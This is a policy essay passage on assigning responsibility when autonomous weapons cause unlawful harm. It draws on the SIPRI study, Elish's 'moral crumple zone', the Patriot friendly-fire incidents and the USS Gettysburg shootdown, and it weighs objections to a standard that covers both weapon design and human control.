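If engineers, testers, commanders and operators all share in a decision, each can blame somebody else. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin 2022), examines two legal ways to deal with this. A state can be responsible for breaking the law of war through the conduct of any of its agents, and an individual can be criminally responsible for a war crime, such as using an autonomous weapon with the intent to attack civilians.

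The study identifies four obstacles to tracing a violation back to people:

- States disagree about what the law of war requires of people who develop and use autonomous weapons, so they may also disagree about whether anyone broke it.
- The weapons can be unpredictable. It is disputed whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, and failing to take precautions in an attack is not in itself an international crime.
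- Many people are involved, and it is often unclear which of them had to carry out a particular duty.
- Investigators may be unable to work out why the software acted as it did, although digital logs could make other parts of an investigation easier.

Suppose the drone destroys a bus because an engineer trained it on too few pictures of buses, a tester overlooked the problem, and the operator had ten other alerts to check. If none of them intended to harm civilians or knew that it would happen, a court might not convict any of them, even though the state could still be responsible for an unlawful attack.

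A stage-by-stage standard can deal with the third obstacle by giving each duty to a named person, though it can't change criminal law. Bo and colleagues similarly want states to work out who should do what, when and where. If a tester had to list known failures and left out buses, the army could discipline the tester without proving a war crime. One official should also have to accept the combined risk of the weapon and its operators. Otherwise, everyone could do their own part adequately without anyone asking whether the whole arrangement was safe.

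The opposite danger is that the last person involved takes all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, a human operator with little real control absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

The Patriot cases came close to this but ended differently. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who ordered the launchers to "ready", because he did not stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided no disciplinary action was warranted. It also found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*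 (2004).

Sparing the crews was probably right, but it doesn't make anyone answerable for the earlier failures. Hawley traces these to choices that software engineers, trainers and commanders made over many years. By 2003 it would have been hard to say which of them should have warned the crews.

A more recent case is harder to judge. In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two Navy F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles fired by the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group. The cruiser shot down one jet, whose crew ejected in time, and narrowly missed the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Navy's investigation held the captain responsible for wrongly deciding to fire.

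The captain had been working with a faulty identification system, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The Navy later found the same kind of software problem across its fleet and has since spent more than $55 million correcting the ships' combat software. The Gettysburg had also operated with its carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days.

This looks partly like a moral crumple zone, but the investigators concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with both the equipment and the crew. They also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy said it had held "all the operators involved" accountable but did not disclose their names or any punishments, so outsiders can't tell whether it divided the blame fairly.

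A fair rule would judge people by their duties and the information they received. If the drone's operator saw a bus clearly, had time to stop the strike and approved it anyway, the operator should be held responsible. If the operator was supervising 18 drones, the person who set that number should be held responsible. If testers knew that the drone confused buses with launchers but told nobody, they should be held responsible for not reporting it. Investigators could tell these cases apart only if the drone's records included what was on the screen and how long the operator had to respond, as well as the approval itself.

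### Objections to a two-part standard

Critics could fear that armies will use good design as an excuse for weak oversight. An army whose drones test very well might cut operators' training or assign more drones to each operator. Something similar happened with the Patriot missile system. Hawley writes that after its apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted the system too much, cut its crews' training and used less experienced operators.

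Human control during an attack can also become an excuse for neglecting the judgment built into the weapon, as when officials left Patriot's classification problem to its operators. A standard that covered only one kind of human involvement would make this worse, because nobody would have to examine the other. A standard covering both would need a firm minimum for each. For instance, a better target profile could justify a longer mission, but it could never justify giving an operator more alerts than one person can check. If the army wanted to change the operators' training or workload, it would have to repeat the combined test.

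Another objection is that outsiders cannot verify a weapon's software, because states will not show their code to rivals and could replace it minutes after an inspection. This is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on design rules. But it applies almost equally to rules requiring human control during an attack, because an outsider who sees a drone strike a launcher usually can't tell whether a person approved the strike.

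Inspectors would learn more from tests, records and accident reports than from code, and states can share some of this evidence without revealing how a weapon works. The Defense Science Board kept its full report on Patriot secret but published a summary of the main failures. The British inquiry into the Tornado had access to American witnesses. States share such evidence much more easily with allies than with enemies, so a treaty would depend heavily on each state's honesty about its own reviews.

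Even a state's own reviews can fail if the people who run them want the weapon in service. Hawley (2007) describes a test of new Patriot software meant to correct the faults of 2003. Simulated attacks on friendly aircraft were still far too common, and the crews had not reached the required level of skill, but those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems. The person who approves a weapon should therefore not work for its developer, and a national audit office or a committee of legislators should be able to see the failures.

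The objection governments will probably take most seriously is that a demanding standard favours less careful rivals. While one army tests its drone on lookalikes and trains more operators, another could send thousands of untested drones into battle.

Carelessness also harms the military itself. Of the 11 targets that American Patriot units engaged in Iraq, two were friendly aircraft, and the restrictions that followed left troops with less protection against missiles. An army that knows when its weapons fail can use them more confidently near its own forces. Governments can also reduce the burden of these checks by matching them to the danger, with quick reviews for small updates to a ship's gun and longer ones for drones that search populated areas.

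This reply is weaker when the people at risk are the enemy's civilians. An army may lose little militarily by killing them, and a careless rival could gain from longer missions and fewer operators. The ban on attacking civilians still applies when the other side ignores it, so a government can't justify using an unreliable drone because its enemy uses one. But it may have to accept that some launchers will escape because its drones turned back when they lost the link to their operators.
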